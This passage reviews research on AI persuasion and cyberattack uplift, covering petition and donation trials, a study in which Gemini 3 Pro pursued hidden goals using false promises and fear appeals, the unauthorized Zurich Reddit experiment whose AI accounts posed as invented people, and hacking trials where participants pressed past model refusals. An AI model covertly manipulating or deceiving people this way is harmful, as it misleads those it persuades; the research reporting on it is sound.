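Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They covered only two issues, raising the American minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page.

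Their effects look much larger than the others because they were measured differently. Participants answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to two categories, support or no support. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement therefore counts as a full conversion, while someone who moves from strong to mild disagreement counts as no change. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, which cannot be compared with 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

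The experiment allows a comparison with ordinary campaigning. A video of a human advocate raised support on immigration by 13.5 percentage points, about two thirds of the chatbots' effect. However, the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the extra time could explain some of the difference. The comparison on the minimum wage is even weaker, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page and Chen and colleagues had to estimate its effect from an earlier study.

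Anthropic's Claude models came first in both rounds and xAI's Grok 4 last or nearly last. On the minimum wage in November, the effects were 16.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4, each with a standard error of 1.4. The gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5 could easily be.

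The instruction to use facts and evidence brought no overall gain this time, although its wording in the August round was the same as in the 2025 British experiments. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 20.4 percentage points without it and 11.0 with it. In a separate analysis of the conversations, attitude change was strongly related to calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, and almost unrelated to heavy use of sources and numbers. Part of the relation with calls to action may arise because a chatbot is more likely to propose action to someone who already seems convinced.

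### Against human experts

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person would in the same conversation. In the first three studies of the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find people who could match AI. They recruited 132 ordinary Prolific workers and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

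The experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week's notice of the issues. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Effect compared with neutral chat, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
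| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also turned more opponents into supporters. Of those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. In the first two studies, no individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded AI's average.

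For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions of coaching. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about half as many factual claims again per conversation, but their effect rose by only one point, a change that could be chance. Measured against the AI conversations in the same study each time, AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's figure of 4.6 comes from an analysis that pools all three studies.)

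The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, whereas the AI normally wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the difference between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

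Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that facts in particular produce the effect. The experiment does show that AI persuades better partly because it can write so much so quickly, and a campaign would have no reason to give up that advantage.

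That explanation also limits how far the result carries over to other settings. In speech, a listener can only take in so many words a minute, so the AI's lead might be smaller. The human persuaders in the experiment were also slower than some real ones, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A call-centre worker with prepared answers could send far more information than they did.

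### How much of the change lasts?

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. In the first three studies, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and still 1.5 points below AI's.

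This follow-up was not preregistered, and about a third of participants did not return. But people who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, and AI's lead remained after several corrections for missing participants.

Together, the follow-up and the earlier work suggest that most of the attitude change disappears quickly, while a small part is fairly stable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months, but about 14% remained in the follow-up after five to ten months. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and issues.

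How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. Someone who wants to win a vote next week loses little if the effect disappears within months, but someone trying to change a country's views on immigration would have to repeat the conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether repeating them maintains, increases or weakens the effect.

### Is a rating a real outcome?

If the feared harm is a changed opinion, an attitude rating is much closer to that harm than a written plan is to a biological attack. There is no better general way to learn someone's opinion than to ask, but people may not answer sincerely, and the results may not apply to people who would never have joined the study.

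Participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Comparing them with a control group that has a neutral conversation does not solve this problem, because only participants in the persuasion group know which answer the persuader was arguing for. The problem was especially clear in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge could also have put them on their guard, so it is hard to say whether it inflated or reduced the measured effect.

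Hackenburg and colleagues reply that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by politeness or careless answers. This is a good reply for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies much less to the 11 points that didn't. Those could have been sincere changes of mind that wore off, or polite answers that people saw no reason to repeat.

The comparison with human persuaders gives a better estimate of how much of those 11 points could be politeness. Participants who talked with ordinary Prolific workers also knew which answer their partner wanted, yet they moved by only 4.7 points in total. If politeness added the same amount whoever the persuader was, and the workers did not otherwise push people away from that answer, politeness could explain at most 4.7 of AI's 12.9 points. This is not a strict upper limit, because people might feel more obliged to a partner who has written them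 several long and helpful replies. But the comparison makes it unlikely that politeness explains most of the immediate effect.

A more serious limitation is that participants were paid for their attention. In the expert comparison they earned about £12 an hour, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But these participants had opened the chat for money, and their interest once there doesn't show that people could be drawn into one without payment. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that the long, dense conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

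Participants in these trials were paid to talk to the AI, so the measured effect is a poor guide to the effect on a whole population, even if every rating is sincere. Suppose one adult in a hundred would have such a conversation without being paid, and the effect on them is the full 12.9 points. The country's average opinion would then shift by about 0.13 points, and that shift would shrink to about 0.02 points once the effect on those people had faded to 1.9. None of these trials measured how many people a real campaign could draw into conversation, which one would need to know to predict its result.

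The participants were also volunteers. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population in age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. They add that, in earlier research, treatments that worked better on online volunteers also tended to work better on representative samples. In the expert comparison, AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. These checks make it fairly safe to conclude that AI would also beat the human persuaders among other people who agree to such a conversation. They cannot correct for differences between people who sign up for studies and people who never would, because everyone in the data signed up.

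Even a sincere and lasting change in someone's rating may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a fourth study with real donations, and other experiments have used petitions.

### A person with AI, or AI instead of a person?

None of these experiments is an uplift trial in the strict sense, because the researchers never gave some persuaders an AI assistant and left others without one. The 2025 experiments and those of Lin and colleagues compared AI with no persuasion, Chen and colleagues added a comparison with a campaign video, and the expert comparison tested AI against people working alone. Of the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, these experiments lack only people working with AI.

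The coached debaters come nearest to a test of how well people persuade with AI help. They had studied the AI's replies but could not consult it during a conversation, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from sending AI-written text. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so even the one-point gain could partly reflect practice. The result shows that people learn little from the AI that they can use unaided, but it does not measure how well they would do with the AI at hand.

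The missing comparison may not matter much for an amateur. Someone with no talent for persuasion could let the chatbot write every message and would presumably do about as well as the AI alone, some eight points better than an ordinary Prolific worker. The result for a skilled persuader is harder to guess. A debater who edited the AI's messages might improve them by tailoring them to the particular person, or might make them less persuasive by shortening and delaying them.

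The effect per conversation also leaves out the number of conversations, which is probably AI's greatest advantage to a campaign. A canvasser can hold about four 14-minute conversations in an hour, while a chatbot can hold thousands at once if enough people are willing to talk to it. An AI only as persuasive as an ordinary Prolific worker could therefore provide a large uplift, but a trial that compared single conversations would show none.

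## Does a change of attitude predict what people do?

Chatbots that change people's attitudes can also get them to sign petitions and give money. But the chatbot instructions that change attitudes most have not produced the most signatures, so attitude ratings poorly predict which method of persuasion will get people to act.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes, and rated both again. The petitions were real, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. The chatbot had instructions to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim, except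 in the control group, where it talked about a neutral topic such as recycling.

Afterwards everyone could sign. To do so, they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models, but the instructions and two of the eight petitions had also changed, so the larger effect doesn't show that models had become more persuasive.

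The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about eight pence. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a dull task that earned the organisation three pence per click, but this effect is not significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. In the second experiment, the share who directed a 25-pence donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 percentage points.

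People are less likely to sign out of politeness than to mark a higher number on a scale, because signing means giving up some privacy and accepting future emails. Some may still have signed because a chatbot had been asking them to for seven minutes. Others may have typed a false name, which the researchers could hardly check because they did not store the details. But politeness matters less when the outcome is an act. A campaign benefits from a signature whatever the motive, and someone who pays a fraudster out of politeness still loses the money.

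### Do the two effects go together?

In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that changed attitudes more showed little tendency to collect more signatures. That tendency should have been strong if attitude change were a good substitute for action. The first experiment had 15 conditions, with five models each given three types of instructions. Across these conditions, the estimated effects on support and on signing had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the two effects rise together in a perfect line. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

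These correlations compare methods of persuasion, and correlations across individual people can differ from them. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot trusted it less and felt less attached to the cause, yet tended to donate more. But across individuals, trust in the chatbot helped predict the decision to donate. Trust ratings can therefore help predict who will give without predicting which chatbot will raise the most. This is only an illustration, because the chatbots' overall personality had no clear effect on donations.

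Fifteen conditions and eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Fisher's method, the standard one, gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both intervals include 0.5, a correlation at which attitude ratings would be of some use for choosing between methods. The first interval is probably too narrow, because the 15 conditions share the same five models and three types of instructions and so are not independent.

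Random error in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. This is a modest problem in the second experiment, where the strategies' effects on signing varied about three times as much as they would by chance (the test statistic was 22.4, and chance would give about 7). Hackenburg and colleagues mostly write, accurately, that they found no evidence of a correlation, but in a heading they state that the effects are uncorrelated, which these data cannot show.

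The instruction to use facts about the issue had done well in the 2025 attitude experiments. In the first petition experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, while instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised it by 0.07. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions.

In the second experiment, the same factual strategy was again among the strongest on attitudes but came last on signing, at 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model choose freely among all the techniques. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments produced 20.6. The seven strategies other than the factual one averaged about 20 points, four more than it did. With around 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone would produce a gap that large at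 most about one time in fifty.

In the first experiment, conditions in which participants reported learning more also had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87, interval 0.64 to 0.96), but not on signing (−0.15, interval −0.61 to 0.39). These intervals don't overlap, even with only 15 conditions. The second experiment gave almost identical correlations, but with only eight strategies, the intervals are too wide to tell the two correlations apart.

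Measuring only attitudes would also have badly understated what the chatbots could do. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies produced no significant change, but all eight raised signing by at least 16 points.

### Changing minds and prompting action

The most plausible explanation is that attitudes and behaviour change in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. They checked whether supporters' attitudes were already too close to the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

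An opponent of electoral reform may find the chatbot's facts convincing enough to move from strong to mild opposition and still not want to sign a petition for it. A supporter who has never got round to signing one may learn little from the facts but sign when the chatbot asks for a commitment. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation, as distinct from persuasion.

Much of the 19.7-point effect comes from getting people to do something they already approved of, so it is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot could get someone to act against their own views. It is more informative about whether a chatbot could help an extremist group turn sympathisers into activists, although signing a petition is a very small step compared with what such a group might ask for.

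A smaller experiment with talking avatars also found that attitudes and choices changed differently. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four avatars, including a beluga whale and a likeness of Greta Thunberg, to talk with a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. All four avatars increased the choice of sustainable products, but only the whale clearly raised environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. This is weak evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour, because participants chose products on a screen without buying them, which is closer to stating a plan than to acting on it.

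### Real money for a charity

The fourth study in the expert comparison compared AI with professional fundraisers at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

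The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' effect is quite uncertain (confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence), so the AI's lead of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more secure than the claim that it was more than three times as effective. Compared with the canvassers, the AI persuaded about six more people in every hundred to donate, and its donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

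AI had also changed attitudes more than canvassers from the same firm did, so attitude change correctly predicted which would do better here, even though it did not correctly rank strategies in the petition experiments. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because with only two options aworthless measure would be right half the time.

The two contests also used different instructions. In the attitude study, the AI argued with facts about the issue. In the donation study, the researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, partly because this had worked in the petition experiments. They did not test whether the AI that was best at changing attitudes would also have raised the most money. AI's advantage over people probably carries over from ratings to donations, but the choice of instructions should be based on trials that measure donations.

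In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group (interval −2.2 to 5.0). This fits the other three studies, in which attitude changes faded quickly.

Whether the effect of persuasion lasts matters less when it leads to an act than when it only changes an opinion. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's attitude later changes back, and a fraudster would likewise keep a victim's money.

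### Manipulation for invented stakes

Petitions and charity appeals are lawful persuasion for causes that many people support. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to study something closer to harmful influence. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a risky investment fund. Others read cards with one-sided arguments. Because the studies compare the chatbot with written persuasion, the effects should be smaller than against no persuasion.

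In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. The table compares this version with the cards, using percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. The first column of results covers only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Topic | Changed sides: chatbot / cards | Signed a petition or asked for expert advice: chatbot / cards | Committed money: chatbot / cards |
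|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% / 31% | 40% / 34% | 15% / 12% |
| Investment | 65% / 35% | 20% / 17% | 62% / 52% |
| Health supplements | 55% / 46% | 21% / 20% | 11% / 10% |

In all three topics, the chatbot changed beliefs more than behaviour. Its effect on how people used their money was clear only for investment, where about ten more people in a hundred put their bonus into the strategy they had just chosen. The topics ranked in the same order by effect on beliefs as by effect on money, with investment first and health last. But two rankings of three topics would match by chance one time in six, and the topics differed in both the cards and what people were asked to do, so this is only a hint that belief change predicts behaviour across topics.

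The petition result is not an independent check on beliefs either. Akbulut and colleagues offered each participant a petition that matched the participant's final view, and they measured signatures for the side the chatbot had argued for. Anyone who changed sides was therefore offered a different petition, so switches to the chatbot's side would have raised signatures for that side even if people had become no more willing to sign.

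Their results also count against judging a chatbot's influence by how often its replies are manipulative. In the policy conversations, a second language model checked the chatbot's replies for manipulative techniques and found them in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on policy beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

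Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment would not be defensible, so they invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, and told participants the truth afterwards. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look up the charities. This is a clever compromise, because someone who believes the money will go to a charity faces much the same decision as a real donor. But participants risked at most a few pounds or dollars, which the researchers had just promised them. People may be far more careful with their savings, and no ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot persuaded participants to give those up.

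### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to study persuasion among people who had not signed up to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and the team posted from dozens of accounts. The Decoder reports that 1,783 AI-written comments earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. A poster gives a delta to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view.

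Nobody on the forum had consented to the experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal.

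The researchers later decided not to publish, and the university promised to review how it assesses such projects, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports. Reddit's chief lawyer called the work "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

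The petition experiments and Akbulut and colleagues' studies also hid the chatbot's purpose, so deception alone does not explain the reaction to the Reddit experiment. People in the other studies had agreed to take part in research and learned the truth at the end, whereas the Reddit users had not consented, and some had confided in or argued with an invented person.

The Zurich team's claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is also doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. That evidence doesn't cover invented life stories, which readers would not believe if they were labelled as AI-generated, but the researchers could have studied AI-written arguments that didn't include such stories. A forum moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers who approach them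 beforehand.

Apart from its ethical problems, the experiment had a limited outcome measure. A delta is a public statement that an argument was good, much like an attitude rating, and it comes from people who had asked to hear the other side. The setting was more natural than a paid survey, but a delta is a weaker outcome measure than a signature or a donation.

### Who would have the conversation?

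Researchers paid everyone who took part in the petition and donation experiments, as in the attitude experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI-driven mobilisation may be getting people to engage at all, and their results support this. The best of their eight strategies produced about one and a half times as many extra signatures as the worst. A campaign could gain as much by keeping the worst strategy and getting one and a half times as many people to talk to the AI.

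It is unclear how hard it would be to get people to talk with a persuasive AI. Online platforms can block automated accounts. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls a chatbot that people already use would not need to attract an audience. The persuasive behaviour of ordinary assistants is therefore a more serious concern than the number of people who would click on a campaign's chat window.

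Fraud raises a further uncertainty, because a fraudster can lie freely but usually lacks the reputation of a charity like Save the Children. Lying may not make a fraudster much less persuasive. In the expert comparison, whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). But those claims were about public policy, and people may be more suspicious when a stranger asks for their bank details.

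So far, persuasion trials have measured real acts only when the acts were small and lawful and researchers paid the participants to listen. A charity could test persuasion on unpaid people by offering an openly labelled chatbot to a random half of its website visitors and comparing donations between the halves. If it counted everyone who was offered the chatbot, including those who closed the window at once, the result would reflect both how persuasive the conversation is and how many people are willing to have it.

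## Does access to AI help people complete cyberattacks in a controlled trial?

Trials have not clearly shown that a chatbot helps people complete a whole cyberattack. In the largest one, which RAND ran for the AI Security Institute, the estimated gains on whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. AI seemed to help novices with the first steps, and in a smaller experiment, novices with AI understood unfamiliar software roughly twice as fast.

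### Scoring without judges

Cyber researchers can often measure success without relying on participants' own reports or expert graders. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system. Participants should be able to read the flag only after breaking in, and a computer checks the string they submit. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) give these objective success criteria as one reason such challenges have become a common way to test AI.

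Objective scoring, such as checking whether a participant captured a flag, is especially useful when some participants have AI, because it doesn't depend on a grader's judgment of their writing. Language models write fluently, so a grader might give too much credit to a well-written plan that would not work, or guess from the style who had used a model.

A flag doesn't show how the participant got it. If a solution is available online, a participant can copy it, and the trial measures skill at searching. Tang and colleagues reduced this risk in their contest by using 17 new challenges. Flags also don't measure partial progress, but Aguirre and colleagues could see how far people got in the RAND trial because they had divided its attack chains into questions.

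### The RAND trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices and others were technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

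*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants faced three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. A chatbot gives advice or writes code, but the person still has to carry out the attack.

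On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gain more, which seems right given the size of the trial. Suppose there were 40 novices in each arm, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

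Even if novices did gain more from AI than technical participants on the easiest chain, they might not on a harder one. Technical participants may have needed little help with the easiest chain. On an attack just beyond their ability, they might benefit more than novices, who would still be far from finishing even with AI. The trial could not test this because neither group completed the harder chains.

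Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they probably took longer than average, so comparing only finishers may understate how much time AI saved those who would have finished anyway.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Unlike Hong and colleagues' biology trial, this one therefore measured the help people can get from models with safeguards. An attacker with an unguarded model might do better than the RAND participants, but the trial can't show how much better. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because those who got furthest into an attack may also have been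 more likely to ask questions that models refuse.

### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most clearly on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, a boost on every task in the chain. They suggest that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

To see why the difference matters, suppose an attack is split into four questions, answered in order. Without AI, 40% of people answer the first question, and half of those who reach each later question answer it. The table uses these invented numbers to show the results if AI helps only with the first question, and if it raises the success rate on every question by a fifth.

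| Share of all participants who answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 (whole attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| AI helps only at the start | 60% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| AI helps equally at every question | 48% | 29% | 17% | 10% |

AI help at the start raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on the first question but by only 2.5 on the whole attack. Help on every question produces a smaller gain on the first question and a larger one on the whole attack. With 78 people in each arm, about four would finish the attack without AI, six with help at the start and eight with help throughout. These numbers are too close for researchers to distinguish the three cases by completed attacks alone, so they also need the results for each question.

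Everyone attempts the first question, but few people reach the last, so a benefit from AI is much easier to detect early in the chain. People who reach a later question with AI may also be weaker on average than those who reach it without, because AI helped some of them get through the earlier questions. Comparing only the people who got that far would then make AI look less useful than it is. It is therefore hard to tell whether AI helped less at the later steps or the trial was less able to detect its help there.

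In the wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps but were no more likely to complete the whole workflow. Similar results in two such different fields make it more plausible that beginners benefit mainly at the start. The same caution applies here, though, because any trial with a very hard final task would tend to produce this pattern.

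If onboarding uplift is real, it could matter more outside a trial than inside one. Trial participants have already agreed to try an attack, so a trial can't measure whether AI increases the number of people who try. With a chatbot's help, a curious teenager who would otherwise have given up in the first hour of confusion may go on to become an attacker. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

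### An earlier study at Meta

Meta had looked for the same effect two years earlier, when it released its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees. Half were experienced in offensive security, and half were technical people without that experience. Each person spent an hour trying to take over a computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour on a different computer with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. Both computers came from the easiest levels of Hack The Box, a commercial service for practising attacks.

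The researchers divided the attack into four phases: exploring the network, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it. A group of 31 novices could have completed 124 phases, so the completion rate rose from about 26% to 31%.

| Result | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with AI | +22% | −6% |
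| p-value for the difference between the hours with and without AI | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Said they learned faster or more efficiently with AI | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Said AI reduced mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

No novice gained full control of either computer. Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible in the main text, but they acknowledge in the appendix that they can't tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix's conclusion is sounder, because a study this small could easily miss a useful effect.

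It also had a serious design flaw. Everyone worked without AI first, so their results with AI include the effect of anything they learned in the previous hour. Some participants may also have been tired or late for a meeting by then, which would have hidden a benefit from AI. Randomising the order would have balanced both effects across the two conditions, but the researchers randomised only which computer each person attacked first.

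Scoring partial progress required human judgement. Participants reported when they had completed each phase, and the study's leader corrected the reports using records of what they had typed. The last phase was easy to check because the participant either ran a command with full control or did not. The second phase was less clear because participants were supposed to report it once they had an idea of what to attack, but the reviewer required them to have found the correct weakness.

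Asking participants whether AI had helped them would have been a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Their impressions correlated only weakly with the time they saved, with correlations ranging from 0.04 to 0.19.

### Understanding software

Researchers found a much larger gain in how fast people understood a program. Working out how software functions without its source code is called reverse engineering. Security analysts use it to study malicious programs, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses or remove copy protection.

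In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues had 24 self-described experts and 24 novices each work on two programs, one with a language model and one without. The model could summarise parts of the code, suggest names for them and look for weaknesses. EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the experiment, reports in a summary that AI raised novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts showed no significant improvement.

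AI helped the experts recognise well-known algorithms up to two or three times faster, and they often spent the time they saved on less familiar parts of the program. But in about 20% of all sessions, participants pursued a false idea that the model had suggested, such as a weakness that did not exist, and took up to twice as long as a result.

People who made more use of the feature for finding weaknesses, the one an attacker would most want, tended to have a poorer understanding at the end. The feature may not have caused this, since people who were already confused may have used it more. The result is also dated, because the experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by default, according to the survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

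With AI, participants also produced about 66% more comments, names and other notes on the code. How well they understood the program was related to the notes they wrote themselves, but not to those the model wrote. If the researchers had counted notes instead of measuring comprehension, they would have found a large but nearly meaningless uplift for the experts too.

Doubling novices' speed of comprehension is an important result, but it concerns one step that some attacks don't need. It doesn't show that novices would break into twice as many systems, because an attacker who understands a program still has to find a usable weakness in it and write code that exploits it. Experts' difficulties with the model's suggestions also show that people who understand code can still follow false leads.

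### What hacking contests add

Contests attract many more people than trials do, but they rarely have a proper control arm. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without AI. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the teams without AI. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled to begin with.

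The AI teams' advantage shrank as skill increased. Their solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. That fits the larger gains among novices in the other studies, but the contest also left the best teams little room to improve, however much AI might help them with harder tasks. According to Hack The Box, which organised the contest, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

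Tang and colleagues studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study could not measure how much the assistant helped. The researchers also let AI agents attempt the same challenges without human teammates. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of about $96.

The way participants used the assistant often limited their results. Novices tended to write vague prompts and repeat questions hoping for a better answer, while experts gave the assistant more technical detail. Experience with AI seemed to make up for some lack of security knowledge. Participants who knew little about such contests but had often used AI for security tasks scored competitively, while some who knew more about security but had used AI less solved few challenges. The groups were small, but the finding suggests that a trial that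 sorts people only by security skill may miss one of the main influences on uplift.

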